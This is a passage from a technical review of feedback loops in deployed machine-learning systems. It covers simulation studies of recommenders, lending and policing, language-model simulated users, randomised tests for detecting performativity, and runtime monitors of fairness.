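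They compared this with a control in which they trained the algorithm once and never updated it. FairSense's comparison of the first and last steps can't isolate the effect of retraining in this way. They also measured segregation by the share of a person's time, τ_q, spent around people from each income group q:

S = (2/3) Σ |τ_q − 1/4|

S is 0 if the time is evenly divided among the four groups and 1 if the person only meets one group. The results for Boston were:

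| Algorithm | What it recommends | Accuracy | Segregation | Venues without visits, weekly retraining | Venues without visits, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own most frequent venues | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| ItemKNN | Venues similar to those the resident visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| UserKNN | Venues that similar people visited | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
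| Markov | Where people usually go after a similar stop | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

Accuracy here means how high each algorithm ranked the venues people actually chose in a later two-month period, before any simulated recommendation could influence their choices.

For UR-POI, retraining accounted for 67% of the venues without visits ((45.8 − 15.1)/45.8). Across all cities and algorithms, 21% to 71% of venues had no visits from simulated residents in the final months, and retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of this loss. After four months without visits, a venue disappears from the training data and the algorithm stops recommending it. The losses were greatest in neighbourhoods that started with few visits, and somewhat greater in poorer ones.

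In every city, the more accurate an algorithm was, the more segregated people became. The most accurate one, UR-POI, scored well by sending people back to familiar places, which left them 15% to 21% more segregated than in the real data. UserKNN and Markov left people less segregated than in the real data, but sent everyone to the same venues, so many others lost their visitors. A company that chose by accuracy alone would reject ItemKNN, even though it was only 4% to 5% less accurate than UR-POI, produced less segregation, and meant fewer venues lost their visitors in all four cities.

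The researchers also simulated a repair that moves less popular venues up the list. In Boston, it reduced the number of venues without visits by 54% to 75%, while accuracy fell by less than 15%.

These losses don't predict closures, because the simulation included only a sample of residents, and a venue without simulated visitors could still have real ones. More importantly, the schedules and distances come from real people, but their reaction to recommendations is assumed. In the main results, everyone follows a recommendation on every food trip, so a restaurant that is no longer recommended gets no chance visits to bring it back into the data. When the researchers let residents in Boston ignore some recommendations, fewer venues lost all their visits, but the ranking of the algorithms by segregation stayed the same. That ranking is therefore more believable than the size of the losses.

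### Do the results just follow from the rules?

A simulation's results depend on the rules written into it. If a rule makes police find more crime wherever they patrol, it's no surprise that the records become distorted. The simulation can still show how fast this happens and what slows it down, but those answers are only as accurate as the rule.

She and colleagues did not compare their results with real outcomes, because they know of no suitable data and collecting it by running a real lender or police force under every configuration would be ethically questionable. Instead, they show that their results agree with earlier models by Liu and colleagues for lending and by Ensign and colleagues for policing. This is weak evidence, because the lending simulation uses the same credit data as Liu and colleagues and also lets scores rise after repayment and fall after default. Agreement makes a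 programming error less likely, but two models that share a false assumption will also agree. For opioid scoring, they had no earlier study of long-term fairness to compare with.

The FairSense paper responds to the objection by saying that the tool is meant to help a team identify which decisions and uncertainties deserve attention, not to predict what will happen. For example, if nobody knows how much a default lowers a credit score, the team can try several values. If the result hardly changes, the team doesn't need to spend money finding out.

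This is a sensible use of a simulation, but the ranking depends on the values a team tries. In the lending study, the cost of a default explained only 1.4% of the variation when it ranged from 16 to 40 points. If the range had been three times as wide, from 16 to 88, and the effect had stayed linear, its share would have risen to about 10%, ahead of the bank's caution. The ranking also leaves out anything the team didn't think of. If rejected applicants turn to expensive short-term loans and no rule covers this, the ranking won't show that it matters. It would help to have two groups write the rules separately and check whether the same factors rank highest.

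Simulations and field experiments have sometimes found opposite effects. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that recommendations in an online shop broadened what each customer bought but concentrated total demand on fewer products. Weng and colleagues mention other simulations with this pattern and a randomised experiment at the music service Spotify that found the reverse. The results may differ because the two kinds of study measure different things. In a follow-up simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the share of choices that followed recommendations mainly affected the starting level of diversity, not how it developed later. An experiment that compares users at one moment could therefore miss later changes. Even so, an effect found in simulation may run in the opposite direction in a team's own product.

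### Language models as simulated people

Some researchers now simulate people with language models instead of handwritten rules. They give a model a description of a person and a situation, and the model generates that person's response. The researchers don't need to write a rule for every reaction, but the assumptions about how people behave are hidden in the model and its instructions.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) checked this approach against 67 past marketing tests at a large online retailer. For each test, they created 1,000 simulated customers from the profiles of real participants, showed them both versions of an advertisement and recorded whether they clicked. The simulated effects were much too large, and their average error was several times the median real effect.

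The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of tests. But always predicting a positive effect would have been right in 57%, and the real tests were so noisy that repeating one would give the same direction only about 69% of the time. The researchers therefore don't consider the 70% clear evidence that the simulation could predict direction.

They had more success predicting the size of the effects. For 16 of the tests, they simulated how customers behaved before the test began, compared this with what those customers had actually done, and used the difference to correct later predictions. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, making the errors roughly nine times smaller. But most real effects were small, so predicting no effect might have achieved much of the same improvement.

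In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) simulated users who also had daily schedules, moods and budgets. Across 55 past tests on a food-recommendation platform, their simulated results followed the real ones more closely than those of earlier simulators. They then used the simulation to choose settings for a real recommender system. After release, users viewed an average of 58.9% of recommended items, compared with 52.1% under the old settings and 53.5% under settings chosen using a standard accuracy measure. This is good evidence that simulated users can help improve short-term engagement. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation may miss rare events and sudden changes in preferences, both of which become more likely over several years.

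Exaggerated reactions like those in the marketing tests are especially misleading in a loop. If the real gain is 0.6 and simulated people react twice as strongly, the simulated gain is 1.2, and the team would see a runaway loop in the simulation when the real one would settle.

The way the instructions are written can also change the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Changing only the layout of a player's description, for example from a paragraph to a table, shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. They argue that stronger claims need more robustness checks, and that claims about policy need the strictest.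 By that standard, a simulation used to help a team decide what to investigate needs less checking than one used to decide how a bank will lend.

Agreement between language models is not enough either, because the models may share the same errors about people. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated user studies for twelve industry projects, in which three models often agreed on the direction of selected results. In one project, simulated clients preferred one version of a contract letter by 17 percentage points, but when the researchers left out the descriptions of the clients, the preference reversed to 16 points the other way. Differences in how the researchers assembled the instructions may explain part of this reversal. The paper presents its findings as ideas to test with real people.

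Accuracy can also differ between groups, which is a problem for fairness studies. According to *ABSClaw* (2026), language models reached only about 30% to 40% accuracy on SocioBench, a test with more than 480,000 survey records, and the results varied considerably by demographic group. A simulator that misjudges one group more than another could produce an unfair outcome that wouldn't occur in reality, or hide one that would.

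Many studies don't compare their simulated people with real outcomes. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on whether the behaviour seemed believable. The comparisons with real marketing and food-recommendation tests cover how people respond to a particular change, not how a loop develops over repeated retraining. Researchers have begun to put users simulated by language models into such loops, as in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), but matching people's response to one change doesn't show that the simulation's errors stay small after 30 rounds.

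A team with older records could test this directly. A lender with five years of data could fit its simulator to the first two years, simulate the next three, and compare the results with what happened. It should also check whether the simulator is more accurate than a forecast that nothing changes, since it adds little if it isn't.

### Rare harmful traces and shared data

FairSense's stopping rule is designed to estimate an average, so it can easily miss serious harm that occurs in only a few traces. If one trace in 100 ends in serious harm, there is a 91% chance that none of nine traces will show it. If the rate is one in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the speed of the policing study, running 3,000 traces would take more than six days for one configuration and nearly two years for all 105.

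Researchers therefore need more efficient ways to search for such traces. One option is importance sampling, which engineers use to estimate the risk of rare failures. Suppose a loop runs away only in a recession, and a recession occurs in 1% of traces. The team could simulate a recession in half of the traces and give each recession trace a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 when calculating overall risk. This requires knowing what triggers the harm. If the trigger is unknown, a program could repeatedly copy the traces that come closest to the limit and continue each copy with new random events. Researchers have yet to show how well either method works for feedback loops in which the model retrains.

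Researchers also need shared data to validate simulators. Bougie and colleagues used private company records, and Hut and Masoero call for larger and less noisy collections of tests. Independent reviews are rare in policing because the companies haven't released their raw data, according to The Markup (2021). A useful collection would cover several systems over several years and record each version of the model, its decisions, the later outcomes and major outside events. It should include people whom the system rejected, although their outcomes are the hardest to obtain. To protect privacy, the organisations that hold the records could keep the last few years of data secret, run other researchers' simulators on their own computers and publish only how closely each simulator matched the secret data.

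## Testing a running system for feedback by randomising its predictions

Every simulation assumes something about how people react to predictions. Once the system is running, a team can measure that reaction by changing some predictions and recording what follows.

### Why watching is not enough

A video platform will find that videos with high predicted watch times this week mostly have high predictions next week too. This would happen without any feedback, because a good video stays good and a school holiday can raise both predictions. Feedback exists only if using a different prediction this week would have changed next week's prediction, and the platform never observes what would have happened.

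Collecting more records doesn't help to establish whether predictions affect outcomes if the model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs. Suppose a lender scores applicants' debts from 0 to 1 and predicts a default risk of half that score, so a score of 0.4 gives a predicted risk of 20%. In the records, the actual default rate is 0.6 times the score. Debt alone might cause this, with the predictions having no effect. Or debt alone might cause a rate of only 0.1 times the score, with each percentage point of predicted risk adding a percentage point of actual risk because the lender charges more interest when the predicted risk is higher. Since 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, both explanations fit every record. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that without further assumptions, nobody can tell such explanations apart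 using records from a model of this kind.

A common way to address the problem is to adjust statistically for known differences between people, but this can fail badly. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, compared such adjustment with randomised experiments on four user settings, including a quality filter. The adjusted estimates were poor for all four settings and got the direction of the effect wrong for three. The study doesn't concern feedback directly, because users chose these settings themselves, but the same difficulty arises when people who receive a high prediction already differ from those who don't. Estimating the gain from successive retraining steps, as Hardt does, can also mislead, because drift from outside causes can look like a feedback loop.

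The team therefore has to introduce variation of its own. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how much they change the predictions.

### Adding a little noise

The gentlest method comes from a group of statisticians at Google and Stanford. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Calculate the prediction ŷₜ for each case as usual.
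2. Draw a small random number νₜ for each case, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and use ŷₜ + νₜ in place of the original prediction.
3. In the next round, check whether the new predictions ŷₜ₊₁ are related to the noise from the previous one.

Nothing about a case determines its noise. Apart from chance, the noise can only be related to the next prediction if the published prediction influenced it. The estimated gain is the slope of a regression of the new predictions on the noise:

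β̂ = Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, νₜ) / Var(νₜ)

Suppose the video platform tosses a coin for each video to decide whether to add 0.1 minutes to its prediction or subtract 0.1 minutes, a difference of 0.2 minutes between the two groups. If the videos whose predictions were raised have predictions 0.12 minutes higher on average than the others in the next round, the gain is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6.

The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is approximately

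s / (σ√n)

where n is the number of cases and s is the natural spread (standard deviation) of the new predictions. With a spread of 0.5 minutes and noise of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.16 for 1,000 videos. An estimated gain of 0.9 would then be compatible with anything from about 0.6 to 1.2, so the platform couldn't tell whether its loop will settle or run away. With 100,000 videos, the standard error falls to about 0.016 and the range narrows to between 0.87 and 0.93. Telling a gain of 1.025 from one of 1.05 would take still more, and doubling the noise helps as much as quadrupling the number of videos.

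The platform can also reduce s by subtracting the part of next week's predictions that is foreseeable from this week's. That part accounts for much of the variation, and Wager and colleagues prove that subtracting it makes the estimate more precise. If predictions vary by 2 minutes between videos but change unforeseeably by only 0.5 minutes, the subtraction cuts the standard error to a quarter, which would otherwise require sixteen times as many videos.

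A single slope is too simple if the platform puts every video with a prediction above 10 minutes on its front page. Moving a prediction from 9.95 to 10.05 could matter far more than moving one from 5 to 5.1. The researchers therefore fit a flexible curve that can include a jump, but the team has to know where to look for the jump. Adding noise shows only the effect of differences between predictions, so it can't detect a boost that all videos receive equally.

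### Loops that nobody knew about

A team can use this method without knowing the route the feedback takes. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a search query has commercial intent. One of its inputs is the expected price of a click on an advertisement. Another team starts using the predictions to fetch more advertisements for commercial queries. More advertisers then compete, the price of a click rises, and the first model rates the same queries as even more commercial. This loop needs no retraining, and the team that built the model might not know that anyone else is using it. If that team gives others only the noisy predictions, any use of them also carries the noise.

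More noise makes the loop easier to measure but the predictions less accurate. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions with a true gain of 0.3, using each week's estimate to subtract the feedback. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 worked about best. At 0.1, the corrected predictions were at first about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones. At 1.3, the early predictions were poor, and the later ones weren't good enough to compensate.

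The method misses loops that run through shared training data. If a company retrains one model on all 100,000 videos, their combined noise changes the predictions for every video, whether its own noise was positive or negative. The comparison cancels out this effect, much as an A/B test with pooled data does.

The evidence that the method works is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The pilot used a search engine's classifier, which the company was about to connect more closely with other predictive systems, but the feedback was artificial. The researchers took about 100,000 cases from historical logs and used half to fit the classifier. They added feedback to the other half with about six rules, which raised certain inputs in the next period if the prediction was positive. They then simulated five periods with noise of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which moves a predicted probability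 of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points.

The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, even though the rules broke the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. The pilot is good evidence that the calculation can work on realistic data. It doesn't show whether the live search engine had a loop, or whether the method would have found one there.

### Forcing predictions in a checkerboard pattern

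Noise injection tracks the same cases from one round to the next. Often, though, the cases are new each round. A lender, for example, receives different applicants every month and may want to know whether its past predictions affect who applies. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed their CheckerBoard detector for this situation.

The detector first divides the values of one input into regions and forces a single prediction in each. In a lender's system, it might predict "will repay" for everyone with a below-average income and "will default" for everyone else. It swaps the two predictions after a fixed number of applicants, called the trial length, and keeps doing so until the test ends.

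In the second stage, the detector compares the first and last applicants of each trial to see which kinds have become more common. It does this separately for people whose forced prediction was correct and those whose forced prediction was wrong. For example, if people who get loans tell similar people to apply, applicants who would repay should become more common where the lender predicts repayment. In the third stage, the detector uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of changes differ by more than chance would explain.

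The researchers tested this on artificial data, with 100,000 cases per run and usually 1,000 cases per trial. Longer trials raised the detection rate because a loop had more time to develop before the swap. The strength of the loop mattered at least as much. When correct predictions made similar cases rarer, the detector found the weakest loop in 4% of runs, a loop ten times stronger in 50%, and a loop a hundred times stronger in 100%.

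In runs without feedback, the detector raised a false alarm between 0% and 20% of the time. Gower-Winter and colleagues set the test's threshold at 1%, so 20% is far more than a user would expect, though they call the rate low. A team could check its own false alarm rate by running the analysis on data from before the system's release, when its predictions could not have affected anything.

Outside drift caused few problems. The alternation protects the test, since a recession is unlikely to reverse direction every time the lender swaps its predictions. The detection rate fell considerably only when sudden changes came more often than the swaps. Gradual drift did less damage, but it would mislead the detector if a cluster of similar cases moved from one region to another within a single trial, because the detector would report this as feedback. A longer trial gives the loop more time to act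 but also gives outside drift more time, so the trial length is a compromise.

The largest practical obstacle is the number of predictions the team has to force. When the researchers gave some of the cases to an ordinary classifier with a fixed cut-off, which created feedback of its own, the detection rate collapsed:

| Cases with forced predictions | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 58% |
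| 50% | 4% |
| 1% | 2% |

The classifier quickly pushed the data to a point where they stopped changing, which left no change to detect. Narrower regions raised the detection rate to 100% at 75%, but at 50% it still reached only 12%. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with forced predictions for everyone and gradually letting the model predict more cases, so the test is suited to the first weeks of a system's use.

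They also compared the CheckerBoard detector with two standard drift detectors. With the fixed cut-off, ADWIN, which monitors the data, beat the CheckerBoard detector at all but the weakest strength. However, ADWIN can't distinguish feedback from outside drift. DDM, which monitors errors, never found the loop, because the loop could make the classifier more accurate.

No dataset with known feedback existed, so the researchers added artificial feedback to three real ones. The detector found it almost every time in the drinking water and loan data, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed completely on the credit card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent, and many harmful outcomes are about that rare.

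### Comparing outcomes after random predictions

A team may want to test only for outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). It randomly assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal probability, ignoring everything known about the case. People act on the predictions, and once the outcomes are known, the team uses a chi-squared test to check whether they differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. The team doesn't need a finished model, so it can run the test while still collecting training data.

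Let α₀ be the rate of some outcome after a prediction of 0, and α₁ the rate after a prediction of 1. At the usual 5% threshold, the estimated number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Suppose 10% of borrowers default after a low-risk prediction and 12% after a high-risk one. The sum of the rates is 0.22 and the difference is 0.02, so N = 3.84 × 0.3916/0.0008, or about 1,900 per group. If the second rate is 10.5%, N rises to about 28,000, because the difference is a quarter as large and each halving roughly quadruples N.

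At these sample sizes, the average result only just reaches the threshold, so the result will fall below it by chance about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about twice as many cases, or roughly 3,800 and 58,000 per group.

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the effects that a test of a given size can't reliably detect. If each group has 1,000 borrowers and 10% of one group default, the test has a better than even chance of detecting a difference only when the other group's default rate is below about 7.5% or above about 12.8%. A lender that detects no effect with 1,000 borrowers per group should therefore say that it has ruled out large effects, not that its predictions have no effect.

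For a real case, the researchers used the Open Bandit data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop. The shop had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page for some visitors. The researchers treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and compared left with right. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

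The effect for men was tiny, and the test detected it in only about 52% of random samples of 100,000. Clicks were also very rare. When the researchers discarded most of the recommendations without a click, so that clicks and non-clicks were equally common, the test detected the effect in 23% of samples of 1,000, up from 5%. This doesn't help much in practice, because the shop still has to show a very large number of randomly placed items to collect enough clicks. The comparison between the sections is even weaker, since a significant result in one but not the other doesn't prove that men and women react differently.

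OPAB also relies on a prediction affecting everyone in roughly the same way. If a high-risk label makes half of borrowers more careful and drives the other half into default, the effects can cancel out, and the test then detects nothing. The test can therefore confirm an effect but not rule one out. Comparing borrowers within separate groups would help, but each group would need enough cases.

The team must also learn the outcome regardless of which prediction it assigned. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, a 2023 paper, describes an old problem with diagnostic tests, where the result helps determine which patients get a biopsy. If only patients with a positive result get one, the records will show more disease in that group even if a coin toss decided each result.

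### From an effect to a loop

The three tests detect different things, so a negative result from one doesn't replace the others.

| | Noise injection | CheckerBoard | OPAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team changes | Every prediction, slightly | Predictions in whole regions, back and forth | Every prediction in the test, completely |
| What it measures | The next prediction for the same case | Which cases arrive next | The outcome of the same case |
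| What a positive result shows | A loop, and its gain | Predictions alter the incoming data | Predictions alter outcomes |
| What it can easily miss | Loops through shared training data | Loops that have settled, and rare outcomes | Effects that differ between people |

An effect on outcomes is only one part of a feedback loop. In the fashion shop, position affects clicks, but this forms a loop only if those clicks influence which items the shop later shows, or where. The team can usually check this in its own code and data, without another experiment.

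Even if the loop closes, it may be harmless. Suppose changing a predicted default risk from 0 to 1 raises actual defaults from 10% to 12%, the effect is linear, and the lender retrains on the results. The gain is then 0.02, so only 2% of any change in the prediction carries over to the next round. With enough cases, a test will detect even very weak effects, so the team should report the size of the effect along with its p-value. A team can also mistake a harmful loop for a harmless one by looking at each system separately, as with the two video platforms whose loops would settle on their own but run away together.

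### When randomising is unacceptable

Running OPAB on a model that recommends palliative or curative care would mean choosing seriously ill patients' treatments at random. No ethics board would approve this when doctors already know which treatment is best for a patient. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that random predictions in lending would mean random interest rates, and they cite regulation as a reason lenders don't do this. The CheckerBoard detector works by deliberately misclassifying people and observing the reaction. A person who receives a false high-risk score from the police could be stopped or arrested because of it.

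These objections apply less to small changes. With an approval cut-off of 70%, noise of 0.1 on the log-odds scale typically moves a prediction near the cut-off by about two percentage points. Only applicants within a few points of the cut-off could get a different decision, and the model's predictions are not accurate enough to place them reliably above or below it. Two identical applicants could still get different decisions, which a lender would find hard to explain to the one it rejected. The lender would also learn little about applicants far from the cut-off, because the noise never changes the decisions they get.

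A team can sometimes randomise something other than the prediction. Randomised trials are acceptable in medicine when doctors don't know which option is better, patients consent, and an independent board reviews the plan. A hospital could randomly choose which doctors see a risk score and still let every doctor choose the treatment. This would measure the effect of using the score at all, which is often what matters most. A police department could randomly assign a few extra patrols to districts. This wouldn't single out individuals, but residents would still bear the consequences of heavier policing.

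In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of ranking without the search company's help, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged volunteers' search results. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, consistently moving the first result down the page could reduce its traffic by as much as 66%. Outside researchers can therefore measure one part of the feedback loop, how ranking affects clicks, but not how the company then uses those clicks.

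Some systems already contain usable randomness. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that organisations sometimes add noise to predictions to protect privacy, or randomise decisions near a cut-off for fairness. If an organisation records the original prediction, the version it used and the outcome, it can estimate the prediction's effect on the outcome without intervening further.

Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that when the likely effect is subtle and random predictions would be unethical, it may be wrong to use machine learning at all, unless another method can detect the effect. This is reasonable for a new system. But if a system is already in use, switching it off for some people is itself an intervention, so a team should first see what it can learn without intervening.

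### Thresholds, natural experiments and staggered rollout

The most widely usable substitute for randomisation is to compare people just above and just below a cut-off. They are nearly alike but receive different decisions, so a sudden jump in their later outcomes at the cut-off probably comes from the decision. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search advertising in which the first position received 0.0048 more clicks per view than the second, an increase of about 21% over the second position's average of about 0.0233.

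The estimate holds only near the cut-off. A loan may affect applicants with a 70% chance of repaying differently from those with a 40% chance. The outcome must also be measurable on both sides of the cut-off. Rejected applicants have no loan to repay, so a lender would have to compare credit scores a year later instead of repayment.

Natural experiments use events that nobody planned. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, worked out when such events are enough to measure how recommendations affect what people watch. Let xₜ be what a user watches in week t, uₜ what the platform recommends, and ξₜ a shock from outside:

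xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

The function g is the effect the researchers want to measure. In one of their examples, a rise in the price of Bitcoin leads many users to start watching cryptocurrency videos, independently of the recommendations, and the platform then recommends more of them. A single shock like this is generally not enough to determine g, because viewing and recommendations then change together. With shocks in two consecutive weeks, the earlier one also affects the later recommendations through r. Two users can then watch the same amount in the second week but receive different recommendations, and comparing their viewing in the third week reveals the effect.

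This method works even if the recommendations follow a fixed rule, provided that the platform responds enough to changes in viewing. Its main weakness for slow feedback is that it assumes each week depends only on the week before. Cheng and colleagues argue that a team can include habits and other lasting influences in the description of the user's current state. But a team that leaves out an important habit could mistake its effect for that of a recommendation.

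Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang found another way to use existing records when the model is more complicated than people's real behaviour. Suppose outcomes depend linearly on income, but the model's predictions follow a curve. Any trace of that curve in the outcomes must then come from the predictions. They tested this with census data and simulated effects, training a second model that took the first model's prediction as an additional input. The second model predicted well under a new prediction rule if their conditions held, but the additional input made it less accurate if none did. This is the least secure of the substitutes for randomisation because the records alone aren't enough to confirm that real behaviour follows the simpler pattern.

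A staggered rollout randomises only the order in which places receive a system. If twelve hospitals introduce a risk score one at a time, a month apart and in random order, six have it after half a year and six are still waiting. A flu season affects both groups, so comparing them helps separate its effect from the score's, and every hospital eventually gets the score. Because whole hospitals switch, the comparison also includes effects that spread among patients within one hospital. But twelve hospitals is a small sample, and the comparison ends when the last one switches, so it would miss an effect that takes two years to appear.

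### Effects that arrive late or spread between people

All of these methods can miss delayed effects. If a rejected loan application lowers a person's credit score a year later, a lender that regresses next month's predictions on this month's noise will estimate a gain of zero. Gower-Winter and Krempl leave delayed outcomes to future work.

One possible solution is to give each person the same noise every month. In a simple loop with a monthly gain of 0.9, a single nudge shrinks to 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 of its size after twelve months, but a nudge repeated every month moves the prediction by about 6.5 times the size of one nudge. This makes a slow loop much easier to detect. But the same people are unlucky for the whole year, and a small monthly disturbance may add up to a large one. Researchers need rules for when to stop such a test, as medical trials have.

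Effects that spread between people cause a different error. A borrower who gets a loan may hire a neighbour who received a low prediction, and the neighbour may then repay a loan of their own. Comparing the two borrowers would understate the effect of the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect this to be a minor problem for web search over short periods, because users rarely see each other's clicks. But shortening a test to avoid this problem also hides delayed effects.

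Randomising whole districts would capture more of the indirect effect. But with 20 police districts, a natural spread of 0.5 and noise of 0.1, the standard error of the gain is about 1.1, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Repeating the test every week for a year would reduce the standard error to about 0.16 if the weeks were independent, but in a slow loop they are not. A better design might vary the share of people who receive changed predictions from town to town. Comparing people within a town would show the direct effect, and comparing people with unchanged predictions across towns would show how much of the effect reaches them through others.

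Statisticians have started to study uncertainty over repeated rounds of retraining. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops confidence regions for the stable point that account for how far the retrained model still is from it. Its tests use synthetic data, partly synthetic education data and a system that routes requests between language models.

None of the three detection methods has yet been tested on an unknown loop in a live system. A company could start with something harmless, such as the order of songs in a playlist, and build in a loop whose gain and delay only one team knows. Other teams could then spend a year trying to find it, which would show how often each method succeeds and how many altered predictions it needs.

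## Monitoring outcomes while the system runs

A team can use randomised tests to look for the loop itself, but it can also watch for the harm without knowing where the loop is or whether one exists. A runtime monitor is a program that does this by reading a running system's record and, after each new entry, estimating a range for the quantity of interest with a stated level of confidence. For a lender, it might report with 95% confidence that the gap between two groups' approval rates is between 2 and 7 percentage points.

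A simulator can produce thousands of evolution traces, but a monitor has only one, the system's real history, which can't be rerun. It must base its estimates on the many decisions within that history, and combining those decisions requires an assumption about how the environment changes between them.

### Outcomes, average bias and current bias

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model each decision about a member of a group as a coin toss, with heads meaning, for example, that the lender approves the loan. The coin's bias, or probability of heads, can change after every toss, including in response to earlier results. To compare two groups, the monitor follows one coin for each.

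Suppose the probability of approval in one group is 60% for the first 1,000 applicants and 40% for the next 1,000. A monitor could report three different quantities:

- The observed outcome is the share of applicants the lender actually approved, which might be 50.6% because of chance.
- The average bias is the mean of the underlying probabilities, 50%.
- The current bias is the probability for the latest applicant, 40%.

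The team can measure the observed outcome by counting, without statistics. That outcome is the right measure for a requirement about what happened over a whole year. For a slow loop, the current bias matters more, because averages lag behind it. If a gap grows steadily from 0 to 10 points, its average over the period is only 5.

### Right at each moment, or at all moments

Cano and colleagues call a monitor pointwise sound if its interval at any given moment has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value. They call it uniformly sound if there is a 95% chance that all its intervals are right. Uniform soundness is a stronger guarantee because every new interval is another chance to be wrong. If a team ran 52 weekly checks on separate data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year would be 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

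An auditor who checks the monitor once, on a date fixed in advance, can rely on a pointwise sound monitor. A team that connects the monitor to an automatic alarm needs the uniform guarantee, or some other way to limit false alarms over the whole period.

### Why no monitor can determine the long run

Without assumptions about how the environment changes, a monitor can report the outcomes so far but not where they will end up. Cano and colleagues prove this with two coin-tossing environments. One produces tails forever, so the long-run share of heads is 0. The other produces tails for the first million tosses and heads ever after, so the long-run share is 1. The two records are identical for the first million tosses, and waiting longer doesn't help because the switch could always come later. The only interval guaranteed to contain the long-run share in both cases is 0 to 1, which includes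 every possible value.

Real lenders don't behave like this, but the counterexample shows that ten years without a change can't by themselves rule out one in the eleventh. This is another reason to write long-term requirements for a stated period, so that the team can count what happened when the period ends.

### What different assumptions make possible

Cano and colleagues survey monitors for several kinds of change:

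| Assumption | What the team must know | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The bias never changes | Nothing more | The bias, now and later |
| The environment moves among visible states | Which state it is in at each step | The bias a limited number of steps ahead |
| The environment moves among hidden states | How quickly it forgets its starting state | The long-run average |
| Each event shifts the bias by a fixed rule | The rule | The current bias and the average so far |

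The two middle rows describe Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors for both. When the states are visible, the method treats each visit to the same state as a new, independent trial with the same probabilities. For example, each time an applicant from group a with a credit score of 3 appears, the lender's decision adds one observation about that kind of applicant. Updates took less than a millisecond. The method assumes that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, so it suits a frozen model better than one that the lender keeps retraining.

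Hidden states make monitoring much harder. Suppose a lender alternates between a lenient phase, in which it approves 90% of applicants, and a strict one, in which it approves 10%, and each phase lasts for about 10,000 applicants. The long-run approval rate is 50%, but after 3,000 applicants in a lenient phase, a monitor that assumes a constant bias would report about 90%, give or take 2.5 points. The monitor for hidden states avoids this error by using the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. To monitor a simple approval rate, it needs more observations than the constant-bias monitor by a factor of 9 times the mixing time, so a mixing time of only ten steps means 90 times as many observations.

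The last row comes closest to a feedback loop. Suppose each heads raises the next coin's bias by 0.01, each tails lowers it by 0.01, and the first four tosses are heads, heads, tails, heads. Before these tosses, the bias had shifted from its starting value by 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. Subtracting these shifts from the results (1, 1, 0, 1) gives 1, 0.99, −0.02 and 0.99, whose average, 0.74, estimates the starting bias. Adding back the fourth coin's shift of 0.01 gives an estimate of 0.75 for that coin. Four tosses are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method can track a moving bias about as precisely as a fixed one if the assumed rule for how the bias moves is correct.

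### Lending and inspections

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to two simulated systems. In the first, a bank's loans change people's credit scores, and the monitor estimates the gap between two groups' mean scores. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, so in a group of N people the mean moves by 1/N. The monitor needs no information about how the bank decides, so the bank can retrain its model without invalidating the estimate.

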